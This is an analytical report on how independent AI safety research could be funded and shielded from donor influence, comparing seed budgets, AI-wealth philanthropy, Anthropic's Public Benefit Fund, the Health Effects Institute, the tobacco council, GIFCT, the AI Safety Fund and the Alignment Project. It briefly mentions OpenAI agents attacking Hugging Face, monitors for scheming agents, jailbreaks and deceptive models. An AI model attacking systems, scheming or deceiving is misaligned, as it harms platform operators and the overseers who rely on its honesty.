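If the remaining dues kept growing at 70% of the planned rate, they would not cover costs until year ten, so the original seed grant would have needed to be about $43.7 million. A rule requiring members to give a year's notice would let the fund collect the full $5.5 million in year four, but its reserve would still run out about seven months into year five.

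A limit on any member's share of the dues would protect the fund better. If the departing member had paid 15%, for example, the loss would have been half as large. With only five or six possible members, though, the fund could not meet a 15% limit without money from foundations or governments. The fund should also set aside the full value of each three-year grant when awarding it, so that researchers do not lose their salaries when a member leaves.

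Late dues are just as dangerous. IOF's dues were nearly four years late, and $30 million would last only three years without dues.

### Coefficient Giving and the new AI fortunes

Founders looking for $30 million or $40 million in seed money would probably start with Coefficient Giving, which supplies more than half of the philanthropic money expected in the field in 2026. It makes grants and advises donors, but it is not a membership consortium. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched it in 2011. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion the organization has given away, and that it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, including global health and animal welfare.

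Other donors are becoming more important. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from people other than herself and Moskovitz in 2025. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it was about a tenth the size of the Gates Foundation that year. Based on his other comparisons, that would be $800 million to $1 billion, so the other donors supplied perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the total.

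Many future donors will have made their money from AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that planned stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. Berger told Smith that American philanthropy would gain around $40 billion a year if donors spent a tenth of that annually. Anthropic listed on 19 November. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* valued the pledged shares at $112 billion at the offer price.

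Moskovitz is an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to KSL. This removes a private conflict of interest, but the non-profit can still give away more money if Anthropic does well.

A researcher paid by such donors is independent of an AI company in that it cannot fire them, but the donors' wealth still depends on the industry. Redwood Research, a non-profit that received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Stan (2026) uses this case in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* to argue that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". In finance, a derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else.

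The argument would be stronger if Redwood had to investigate Anthropic, because a damaging report could reduce the wealth of people whom Redwood's main funder hopes to advise. There is no sign that Coefficient Giving has discouraged criticism of Anthropic, and Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." But a fund would have trouble convincing OpenAI that it was neutral between AI companies if most of its donors held Anthropic shares.

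Older foundations also have some ties to the industry. The Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network, both members of Humanity AI, announced in Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024) that they had bought shares in Anthropic. The shares are probably a small part of their total assets, so the foundations' ability to give depends much less on the AI market than an Anthropic founder's does.

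### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, a month before its listing, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. It has suggested large gifts to non-profits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and work on AI's effects on employment, but it has not promised a share for safety research.

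UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* puts the fund's holding at nearly 850 million shares. At the offer price of $83, the shares were worth about $70 billion. Spending 5% of that each year would provide $3.5 billion, nearly twice the total that the largest AI safety funders expected to give in 2026.

Anthropic's "public good" fund is an endowment in shares, but it lacks the independence that usually makes an endowment attractive. The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new 'public good' fund* describes it as a wholly owned limited liability company "rather than a non-profit", so Anthropic owns the company that holds the shares. The 5% payout rule for American private foundations does not apply to an ordinary company, so the fund could wait years before giving anything away.

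Outside shareholders don't have much say either. A company controlled by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this vote elects three of the seven directors. A separate trust, meant to protect Anthropic's public mission, elects the other four. The trust may restrain the founders, but it exists to oversee Anthropic, and no rival company, government or research body has a place in it. A neutral consortium should therefore treat a grant from the Public Benefit Fund as a gift from Anthropic and count it towards any limit on one company's share of its funding.

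The value of the shares also fluctuates. They opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU. They closed the next day at $88.91, according to Zinner. That second day's fall cut the value of 850 million shares by about $7 billion, nearly four times what the field's largest funders expected to spend in 2026. A $70 billion fund can survive such a fall, but a small research fund that kept its whole endowment in one AI company's shares might have to cancel grants.

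Such a fund would have a conflict of interest too, because its committee would choose studies knowing that their findings could lower the value of the fund's holdings. Suppose the fund held $250 million of a developer's shares and paid for a study that found a serious flaw in the developer's model. If the shares fell by a tenth, the fund would lose $25 million, enough for two and a half years of grants at $10 million a year.

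Linking funding to share prices could reduce it when safety research is still needed. Share prices can fall because interest rates rise or a competitor does better, and the models already in use would still need study after a crash. Some people might see the link as an advantage, because AI companies are worth most when investors expect their models to become more capable, which is probably also when the need for safety research is greatest.

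### Can a donor take the money back?

The best reply to these worries is that donors cannot withdraw a gift they have already made. Once an independent charity has received and sold a donor's shares, neither the donor's later losses nor any anger at the research affects that money. Wallsten's proposed endowment relies on the same principle. The main exception is fraud or bankruptcy, as some recipients of FTX money discovered.

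Most of the new AI money has not yet been given. The co-founders' $112 billion is a pledge, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. TechCrunch estimates, according to UA.News, that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's matching gifts could add $53 billion. The final amounts depend on the share price and on whether employees keep their promises. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press in a report carried by KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

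Some of the shares will also go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The donor cannot take the money back but can wait years before recommending a grant, and a research fund could spend those years trying to please the donor.

A fund that has received a gift in full still hopes for another. If it has enough money for three years, it will start worrying about renewal in the second and may avoid research that would upset its donors. It can reduce this problem by asking for a single large payment at the start. About 526,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price would have covered the $43.7 million seed grant in the budget above, which allows for the loss of the largest member. That is less than 0.1% of the Public Benefit Fund's holding.

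A fund that accepts such a gift should sell the shares as soon as the law allows and put the proceeds into government bonds or a broad mix of investments. It should also leave pledged shares out of its budget until it has sold them. The fund will miss any later rise in the share price, but it will have the money it promised to researchers.

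## Who controls the body, and how funders are kept from shaping results

A fund needs to stop its donors from influencing what researchers find. The usual protection is a firewall, a rule that keeps donors out of decisions on grants, results and publication. The best evidence that a fund needs a firewall comes from medicine, where companies pay for many clinical trials and most reports name the funder.

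### Sponsors and drug trials

In 2017 Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, reviewed studies comparing industry-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review included 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored research had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other research, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 50 of every 100 independent trials found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would.

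The evidence on side effects is weaker. An earlier edition of the review analysed 48 studies and found that sponsored research was less likely to report harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. The 2017 edition had too little data on harms to confirm a difference.

These ratios don't prove that sponsors distort results. A company may drop weak drugs early and pay for large trials only of drugs that are likely to work. It may also compare its drug with a rival given at too low a dose, leave a disappointing trial unpublished or describe a modest result generously. The ratios combine all of these effects. The Cochrane review found that sponsored trials were about as rigorous as others by the usual measures, so an ordinary quality check probably wouldn't reveal the cause.

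Trials that compare two companies' drugs directly help to rule out the possibility that sponsors get favorable results only because their drugs are better. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues examined such trials of newer antipsychotic drugs and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of them. For some pairs of drugs, the winner depended on which company had paid for the trial. Two drugs can't each be better than the other, so the sponsors' choices about design or reporting probably affected the results.

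Joint funding may reduce the problem. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry money. The results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials that industry funded alone (92%) and in 85 of the 106 that had other funders too (80%). The difference may instead arise because public funders choose treatments whose value is more doubtful. Using outside analysts, who can't undo a design that favours the sponsor, made less difference. Results favoured the sponsor in 93% of trials that only industry staff analysed and 87% of the rest, a gap that could be due to chance.

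### Company money in AI research

The evidence on AI is newer and less informative about results. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry is funding more AI papers and that their influence is growing. These papers mostly cite other industry-funded work, and they cite recent research more than other papers do. These citation patterns may have a harmless cause. If companies mostly fund work on large, recent models, the papers will naturally cite one another.

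*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) makes an argument about conflicts of interest but does not measure bias. It points out that technology companies fund research on their products' effects and also control the data needed for that research. Drug companies have some of the same power, but an independent scientist can buy a drug and test it, which is impossible with an unreleased AI model.

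Neither paper shows that company-funded AI research is more likely to reach conclusions that suit the company. This would be hard to test because AI researchers rarely run hundreds of similar trials with the same measure of success. The worry about slanted results therefore rests mostly on evidence from medicine, while the evidence from AI is mainly about who chooses the topics and who gets access. A shared fund could help provide the missing evidence by publishing every grant, its funders and its outcome, including grants for abandoned projects.

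### Seats, caps and votes

The simplest way to limit a funder's power is to limit its votes. A fund might reserve three board seats for companies, three for governments and three for academics and civil society groups, so that no sector has a majority. This fails if the companies choose who fills the other seats, or if those members depend on the companies, as when a professor's laboratory uses free computing power from a developer. A formal role also doesn't guarantee influence. The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI in 2020 because it saw little sign that the partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes.

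Even if each funder's share of the budget is capped at 25%, four AI companies could supply all the money, and they may all dislike the same research. The fund would also need a cap on the industry's combined share. But if companies can provide at most half the budget and everyone else gives $2 million, the fund has to refuse any company money above $2 million.

A supermajority rule, which requires more votes than a simple majority, can protect a minority or give it a veto. On the nine-member board above, a two-thirds rule requires six votes, so the six members from outside the companies could pass a measure without company support. A three-quarters rule requires seven, so the three company members could block any measure by voting together. A veto is useful for changes to the charter because it stops a temporary majority from rewriting the fund's purpose, but it is dangerous for grants and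 publication because it would let companies block a study of their own products.

Term limits stop one person from running a board for decades, but they do little to prevent capture if the same funders choose every replacement. Frequent turnover can also leave the permanent staff as the only people who know how the fund works. Long service isn't always a bad sign. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, chaired the Health Effects Institute, an American research funder, for its first 21 years and was widely trusted because of his independence.

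### Committees, conflicts and publication

Many funds leave scientific decisions to a separate committee, so that the board sets the budget but doesn't choose the projects. This works only if the committee controls all the research money. If donors can also pay for projects the committee never sees, its respected scientists lend their reputations to research they did not choose. Donors can also weaken a committee by choosing its members or by replacing those who approve unwelcome studies.

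Conflict-of-interest rules usually require people to disclose their interests, withdraw from some decisions or stay off the committee. Disclosure is the weakest of these measures. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with each other or with other drugs. Of the 95 that declared industry funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role. According to one, the sponsor had no part in the design or analysis. In the other 19, the sponsor had provided the drug, analysed data or helped to write the paper. Readers of the remaining 75 would know who paid for the trial but not whether the sponsor had influenced the results.

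Asking members to withdraw from decisions works when few of them have a conflict of interest. If five people on a seven-person committee own shares in the same developer, only two are left to judge any study of its models. Excluding everyone with a conflict is safer, but it would rule out many of the leading experts, because AI companies employ them and former employees often keep their shares. A reasonable compromise would exclude current employees and shareholders, and ask former employees without shares to withdraw from decisions about their old company.

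Grant contracts should also give researchers the right to publish whatever they find. Even then, a company can delay a paper by asking for repeated checks, or refuse the researcher access to its next model after the paper appears. A researcher who expects this may never write the paper. The fund could reduce this pressure by negotiating access for all its grantees at once, so that a company would have to shut out the whole group to punish one of them.

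Some AI safety findings, such as a reliable way to make a model help with a cyberattack, could be dangerous to publish. Contributors would then have a legitimate reason to ask for secrecy, but they might also use that reason to hide embarrassing results. An independent reviewer should therefore decide what to withhold, within a fixed period such as 60 days. The fund could still publish the general finding and say that it had removed the details.

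### Who chooses the questions?

Funders can get around all these protections by choosing the subject of the research. Suppose several developers give $10 million a year to a fund with an independent committee and full publication rights, but its charter covers only jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Even if the committee chose the best scientists and every paper were honest, none of the money would pay to find out whether the developers keep their safety promises. Checking the papers for bias would not reveal this omission.

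Funders should be able to suggest topics, but not to rule others out, because developers often see problems in their unreleased models before anyone else does. The committee could publish funders' suggestions alongside its own decisions, so that outsiders can see how often it agrees with them. It could also reserve part of the budget, perhaps a quarter, for questions that researchers propose.

### The Health Effects Institute

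The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has used most of these protections for over four decades. It is an American non-profit created in 1980 that funds research on air pollution and health. Its main funders are the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions, and the companies that make the vehicles.

The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) describes how the institute separates its sponsors from the science. Sponsors approve the members of the board, which appoints the scientific committees, but nobody affiliated with a sponsor can serve on the board or the committees. Sponsors, scientists and other groups suggest priorities for a five-year plan, and the research committees make the final choice.

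A study then goes through the following steps:

1. The research committee and staff publish a call for proposals.
2. Outside experts score the applications, and the research committee assesses the best of them.
3. The board approves the selection after checking how the committee made it.
4. The research committee follows the study's progress. Independent auditors check some studies, including those likely to affect regulation.
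5. A separate review committee, which had no part in choosing the study, examines the final report with help from outside reviewers.
6. HEI publishes the report together with the review committee's critique.

The separate review committee matters because the people who chose a study have a reason to want it to look successful. HEI also promises to publish all results and the underlying data, except confidential information such as participants' personal details. It takes no policy positions, which makes it easier for opponents in a dispute over regulation to use the same research.

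The Health Effects Institute (HEI) spent $4.82 million on studies in its main research programmes in the year to June 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It spent another $1.54 million on planning, selecting, managing and reviewing them, or 32 cents for every dollar of research. The scientific review alone cost about 8 cents per dollar. These costs seem reasonable for research that both sides of a dispute will accept, but an AI fund that promised to spend almost everything on grants couldn't afford them.

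Sponsors still have some influence, and HEI's firewall protects its results much better than its choice of questions. Sponsors could use their power to approve board members to keep out a strong critic, and they decide every five years whether to renew their support. HEI's plan states that it has broadened its scope partly "to respond to sponsor concerns".

### Testing the Harvard Six Cities study

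HEI's best-known test involved a study it had not funded. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported that, after adjusting for smoking and other risks, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted. This study and a larger one using American Cancer Society data provided the scientific basis for air pollution standards that EPA set in 1997. Industry groups and lawmakers questioned the findings and wanted to see the data, but the researchers had promised to keep participants' health information confidential.

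Harvard agreed to let HEI organise an independent reanalysis. HEI appointed a new team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked the data against the original records, repeated the calculations and then tried other statistical methods. Its report, published in 2000, put the increase in the death rate at 28%, almost the same as the original figure. According to HEI, the team confirmed the findings of both studies while protecting participants' privacy.

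The result is good evidence of HEI's independence, because it supported regulation that much of industry opposed. But it is only one case, and HEI has an obvious reason to celebrate it. A reanalysis also could not prove that pollution caused the deaths, since the cities might have differed in ways nobody measured. It did settle whether the researchers had made a mistake or picked a convenient method, without either side having to trust the other.

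An AI fund could offer the same service. If a developer disputed a study that found its model deceptive, the fund could give a new team confidential access to the model and the original data. The fund and developers would need to agree on the rules before any dispute, because a company facing a damaging result would have little reason to cooperate.

### HEI's funding in 2025 and 2026

HEI's neutrality depends partly on a balance between its funders. When GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) reviewed the institute for Congress, EPA shared the institute's costs with 24 vehicle and engine makers. EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results* describes EPA paying half of the core budget and 28 companies paying the other half. HEI's accounts don't show how the companies divide their half, so an outsider can't tell whether one or two of them dominate it. A new fund should publish each company's share.

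The split was far from equal in the year to June 2025. EPA's grant for HEI's main air pollution programme provided $2.22 million, down from $4.30 million a year earlier. Industry gave $5.25 million, or 70% of the combined amount. That may overstate the vehicle makers' share, because the industry figure could include oil and gas companies' money for HEI's separate energy programme. EPA also paid $5.14 million under contracts for energy research. Including those contracts, EPA supplied 56% of HEI's total revenue of $13.25 million and industry 40%.

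HEI spent $15.74 million that year, $2.49 million more than it received. Its net assets fell to $5.88 million from $10.56 million two years earlier. Donors had restricted $3.80 million of that $5.88 million to particular uses, which left $2.09 million, enough for about seven weeks of spending at the 2025 rate.

A new EPA grant has made the next few years more secure. HigherGov, a website that compiles government award data, lists a grant of $15 million over five years from September 2025. That averages $3 million a year, 30% less than EPA's core grant provided in the year to June 2024. If industry continued to give $5.25 million a year, EPA would provide 36% of their combined funding. HEI could restore an equal split by refusing some industry money, but its deficit would grow.

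The grant came from EPA's Office of Air and Radiation. In July 2025, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the elimination of HEI's other EPA sponsor, the Office of Research and Development. According to HigherGov, EPA has already committed the full $15 million, which gives HEI some protection from annual budget cuts. Congress cut EPA's overall funding for fiscal year 2026 by 3.5% to $8.82 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). But EPA can still cancel the grant, as it did to hundreds of other recipients in 2025.

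Government money also comes with political aims. The goals listed for HEI's new grant include clean air, but also restoring "American energy dominance" and bringing back car industry jobs. There is no sign that these goals have affected HEI's choice of studies, but an AI fund should still give a government sponsor no more control over results than it gives a company.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

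The Council for Tobacco Research was not independent, even though it too had independent scientists. American tobacco companies created it in 1954 as the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer. They announced it in newspaper advertisements across the country and promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". Their public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, helped design and run it.

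The council's scientific advisory board chose most of its grants, and many went to respected university researchers. Much of the work was on the basic biology of cancer and other diseases rather than on whether smoking caused them. The industry could then point to the research as proof that it took the question seriously, and argue that scientists hadn't settled it. A 1991 survey found that nearly all the scientists with council grants believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal, diseases, but most of their studies didn't test that belief.

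The council also funded "special projects" that did not need approval from its scientific advisory board. Industry lawyers chose these projects, often to help with lawsuits and to find friendly expert witnesses. Outsiders learned the details mainly from internal documents that emerged decades later. The council closed in the late 1990s as part of the industry's legal settlements with American states. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major companies had conspired to deceive the public about smoking and had used the council to do it.

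An AI fund might catch something like the special projects if its rules banned any spending outside the committee's process and required a public list of all grants. It would be harder to write a rule against the other tactic, paying for good science on a different question, because the advisory board could honestly say it had chosen its grants on merit.

### The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

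The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is more open about who is in charge. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017 to help technology companies keep terrorist material off their services. It mainly shares information and tools, such as digital fingerprints of known videos, but it also supports academic research.

Companies hold every seat on GIFCT's board. GIFCT's *Governance* lists Meta, Microsoft and YouTube as permanent members, and the wider membership can elect up to two more companies each year. Discord and Twitch hold those seats in 2026. X, formerly Twitter, was on the board described in GIFCT (2022), but the forum no longer lists it.

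The outsiders sit on an Independent Advisory Committee. Most of its members come from civil society, broadly defined to include researchers and technical experts, and its chair can't represent a government. Six national governments, the European Union and a United Nations body also have places. The committee meets alongside the board and writes an annual report on the forum's priorities and past performance.

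The committee can advise the companies but can't make them do anything. The board also reviews and updates the committee's membership, so the companies have some say over who advises them. Under GIFCT's *IAC Terms of Reference* (2021), the committee's role was to "provide guidance and assess progress", and its role is much the same under the *IAC Terms of Reference* (2026).

This arrangement is defensible for a body whose members share sensitive information about their own services. Outsiders can't easily run a company's moderation system, and a published report can embarrass a board into acting. The forum's governance page links to the board's reply to the committee's 2023 report, but not to any reply to the 2024 report. A research fund should at least require its board to answer every recommendation in public by a set date. It would still need independent people to make the grants, because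 contributors could otherwise reject a study of their own models as long as they explained why.

### What distinguishes the three

| | Health Effects Institute | Council for Tobacco Research | GIFCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Funds and reviews research | Funded research | Helps companies share information and tools |
| Main funders | A regulator and the companies it regulates | Tobacco companies | Technology companies |
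| Who governs it | People unaffiliated with sponsors | Tobacco companies | Technology companies |
| Role of independent experts | Choose the studies and review the results | Chose most of the studies | Advise the board |
| How companies can get their way | Suggest topics, approve board members or stop paying | Could fund projects that the experts never approved | Can outvote or ignore the advisers |

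HEI, GIFCT and the tobacco council all recruited respected outsiders, so you can tell little about a new fund from its list of distinguished advisers. The important difference is who decides when the outsiders and the companies disagree. At HEI, the scientists decide and the companies can only advise, while at GIFCT the roles are reversed. The tobacco council's scientists made real decisions, but the companies could pay for other research without their approval.

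HEI also benefited from having funders who wanted different answers. EPA had based its 1997 standards partly on the Six Cities study and would have been embarrassed if the findings had not held up, while much of industry would have welcomed that. Each side had a reason to watch for favours to the other. Tobacco companies competed for customers but wanted the same answer about smoking, so having several of them as funders did not make the council more neutral.

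An AI fund could copy HEI's committees within a few months, but it may struggle to find an equally useful pair of funders. Although AI developers compete for customers and staff, they might all prefer not to learn that their systems need expensive new safeguards. A government that wants its own companies to win an international race might share that preference. The fund would be more neutral if the other half of its money came from a regulator that is accountable for accidents, or from foundations that own no shares in AI companies.

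## How pooled money reaches researchers: the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project

The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project take money from rival AI companies and other donors and give it to outside researchers. They are much younger than the Health Effects Institute, but together they have made more than 70 grants, enough to trace the process from the call for proposals to the finished work.

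### The AI Safety Fund's two rounds

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic donors: Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and the Packard and McGovern foundations. Together they committed more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an American non-profit consultancy that also worked on subjects such as climate and food, would administer the fund. According to the institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), an advisory board with a range of perspectives would help guide the fund.

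Six months later, in April 2024, the fund announced its first grants. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, they went to researchers the fund had approached itself, for work on new ways to evaluate frontier models. Approaching researchers directly saves time, but it favours those the organisers already know.

Any eligible applicant could apply to the second round. In November 2024 the AI Safety Fund reported on its grants so far and published two requests for proposals, its *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity and its *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity. Both offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project and had a deadline of 20 January 2025. In December the fund added a third, its *RFP* (2024) on AI agents and synthetic media, with a limit of $500,000 and a deadline of 31 January. No project could last longer than a year.

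The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published on 11 December 2025, lists 11 recipients who shared more than $5 million. The average grant was about $455,000 ($5 million ÷ 11) or slightly more. The fund received over 100 proposals, so fewer than 11% succeeded.

Almost 11 months passed between the first deadline and the announcement, nearly as long as the longest project the fund would support. The successful applicants probably heard earlier, since the forum wrote that they had already received the money. Even so, a team that proposed in January to test the best available models may have found that newer ones had come out before it could start.

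### After Meridian closed

Meridian ran out of money less than four months after the first deadline. The Frontier Model Forum dates the closure announcement to June 2025, but the notice from the Meridian Institute (2025) is dated 12 May. Meridian blamed a shrinking pipeline of work and the funding climate for American non-profits, neither of which had much to do with AI. It planned to lay off most of its staff and close fully by the end of September. The fund had eight donors but only one administrator, which depended on other work to survive.

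The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund from Meridian, and the grants went ahead. But the forum is a trade association whose members include all four of the fund's corporate donors. A grantee whose test embarrassed OpenAI would now answer to an association that OpenAI co-founded and helps to pay for, whereas OpenAI did not control Meridian.

The fund had told applicants that it was independent of its funders and that criticism of them would not rule out a grant. Applicants wrote their proposals on that understanding, then got the results from the forum, which is the funders' association. The forum described the selection as rigorous but did not name the reviewers or say whether Meridian had chosen the grantees before it closed.

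The list of winners shows no obvious favouritism. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build monitors that detect when AI agents are scheming, meaning pursuing hidden aims. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is studying the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer. Either project could produce results that developers dislike. But outsiders would also need to see the rejected proposals to know whether the selection was fair.

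An unofficial copy of the AI Safety Fund's website lists the forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage of the transfer. The connection could help the fund find useful problems, but it also gives developers more influence over which problems the fund considers useful.

That influence matters for the remaining money, which the Frontier Model Forum says will go to "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research. The forum has not published the balance, but it is probably well under $5 million, because the second round used about half of the original $10 million and the first round and running costs came out of the rest. That would pay for at most about ten average-sized grants.

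The donors could have protected the fund's independence by naming a reserve administrator at the start. Transfers from one administrator to another are fairly ordinary. Meridian planned to find new hosts for the other organisations whose money it held.

### The Alignment Project's sixteen backers

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. By the time it announced its first grants in February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* names 16 backers, including the institute itself:

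| Kind of backer | Names |
|---|---|
| Governments and research bodies | AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services |
| Philanthropic and venture funders | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

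OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about 21% of the total. The institute did not publish the other backers' amounts when it announced the grants, so outsiders can't calculate how much AI companies gave altogether.

The Alignment Project is only partly a pooled fund, because its backers can make some decisions separately. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The institute's *How to apply* adds that funders other than the British government may set their own grant terms. Applicants therefore apply once but may contract with a single backer.

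This arrangement probably makes it easier to recruit donors, since each keeps some control. It also weakens the firewall, because the project's rules allow a company to score a proposal to study its own models, which the Health Effects Institute's rules would prevent. There is no evidence that a company has done this.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants began with a short form that allowed 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned work and 200 on the budget. The institute's researchers judged each idea on its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on whether the team could deliver it. Shortlisted teams then had about four weeks to improve their proposals with help from one of these researchers, called a research sponsor.

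The sponsors had no part in the final assessment. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that this was to prevent them from arguing for proposals they had helped to develop. A separate panel made recommendations, and a selection board decided.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is less than 7.5% of all applicants and 59% of those shortlisted. The short first form spared about 700 rejected teams from writing a full proposal. The AI Safety Fund's timetable had only one stage, so its roughly 90 unsuccessful teams probably did write full proposals.

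Seven outside experts advise the project on its direction and research focus. One, the leading AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the 60 grants. Another, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted. The institute promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and its account of the selection process gives these advisers no role in choosing grants. It could remove any doubt by publishing who withdrew from which decisions.

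The institute planned to decide on applications within eight to ten weeks of the September deadline. Its Challenge Fund, a smaller scheme with grants of up to £200,000, had the same timetable, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Bringing in other funders therefore did not lengthen the planned process. But the institute had allowed only a week to judge the first-stage forms, which for 800 applications would have meant more than 110 a day.

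Ministers announced the grants just over five months after the deadline, at the end of an AI summit in India, so some of the delay may have been for publicity. The Alignment Project still took about half as long as the AI Safety Fund while handling roughly eight times as many applications. It could rely on an institute with more than 100 technical staff, while the AI Safety Fund lost its administrator halfway through.

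| | AI Safety Fund, second round | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Meridian, then the Frontier Model Forum | AI Security Institute |
| Applications | Over 100 | Over 800 |
| Grants | 11 | 60 |
| Total | Over $5m | £27m (about $36m) |
| Average grant | About $455,000 | About £450,000 ($600,000) |
| Deadline to announcement | Between 10 and 11 months | Just over 5 months |
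| Length of projects | Up to 1 year | Usually 6 to 24 months |
| Computing power | None advertised | Cloud and API credits |
| Models | Mainly deployed ones | No promise of unreleased ones |
| Publication | Open release preferred | Terms depend on the funder |

The project moved quickly but did not become a regular programme. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology promised a second round for that summer. By August the institute said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. With 16 backers, the project could probably have survived losing one donor, but only the institute ran the applications, so its change of plan was enough to stop the next round.

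### Cloud credits and access to models

Amazon Web Services offered the Alignment Project up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Split equally among all 60 projects, that would be up to about £83,000 each. The Alignment Project also offers API credits, which pay for queries to a company's model.

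It is unclear whether the £27 million includes the cloud credits. If it includes all £5 million of them, the average cash grant falls to about £367,000, or roughly $490,000, much closer to the AI Safety Fund's average. Credits are useful for experiments that a university could not afford, but they can't pay salaries and can usually be spent with only one supplier. They probably also cost the supplier less than their face value. A fund should therefore report credits separately from cash, especially if it limits each company's share of the budget.

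Researchers are reimbursed monthly, after they report their progress. A project with £450,000 over 18 months spends an average of £25,000 a month. A university can easily cover that while it waits for reimbursement, but a new non-profit might not be able to. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

Access to unreleased models is the main reason for preferring a joint laboratory to a grant-maker, and neither fund does much to provide it. The AI Safety Fund said at the start that it would support research only on deployed models, even though four of its donors were developing new ones. The AI Security Institute has priority access to leading models for its own work, but it offers grantees money, computing power and expert advice. A future fund could ask developers to provide model access as part of their contribution. The developers and the fund would have to agree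 on security rules before any researcher applied.

### Freedom to publish

The AI Safety Fund gave applicants clearer terms on openness. Its reviewers preferred work that researchers would release under an open licence, but applicants could ask to limit access where a release might cause harm or invade privacy. This seems sensible for research on dangerous abilities, provided someone independent judges the exceptions.

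The Alignment Project sets publication limits case by case, depending on the funder and the project. The AI Security Institute told applicants to check with their funder before releasing results. Researchers may therefore not know what restrictions they face until they have spent weeks on a proposal.

Venture capital makes this harder. The project can direct commercial applicants to investors, who buy shares in the company. An investor in a start-up that sells a tool for monitoring AI systems may want to keep its method secret, even though other researchers would learn more if the start-up published it. Academic and non-profit applicants typically receive grants. They own their inventions but give the project a free worldwide licence to use them and to let others use them.

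It would be better if all the backers accepted one set of publication terms before the call opened. Some might refuse to join, but the fund would find that out before researchers depended on their money.

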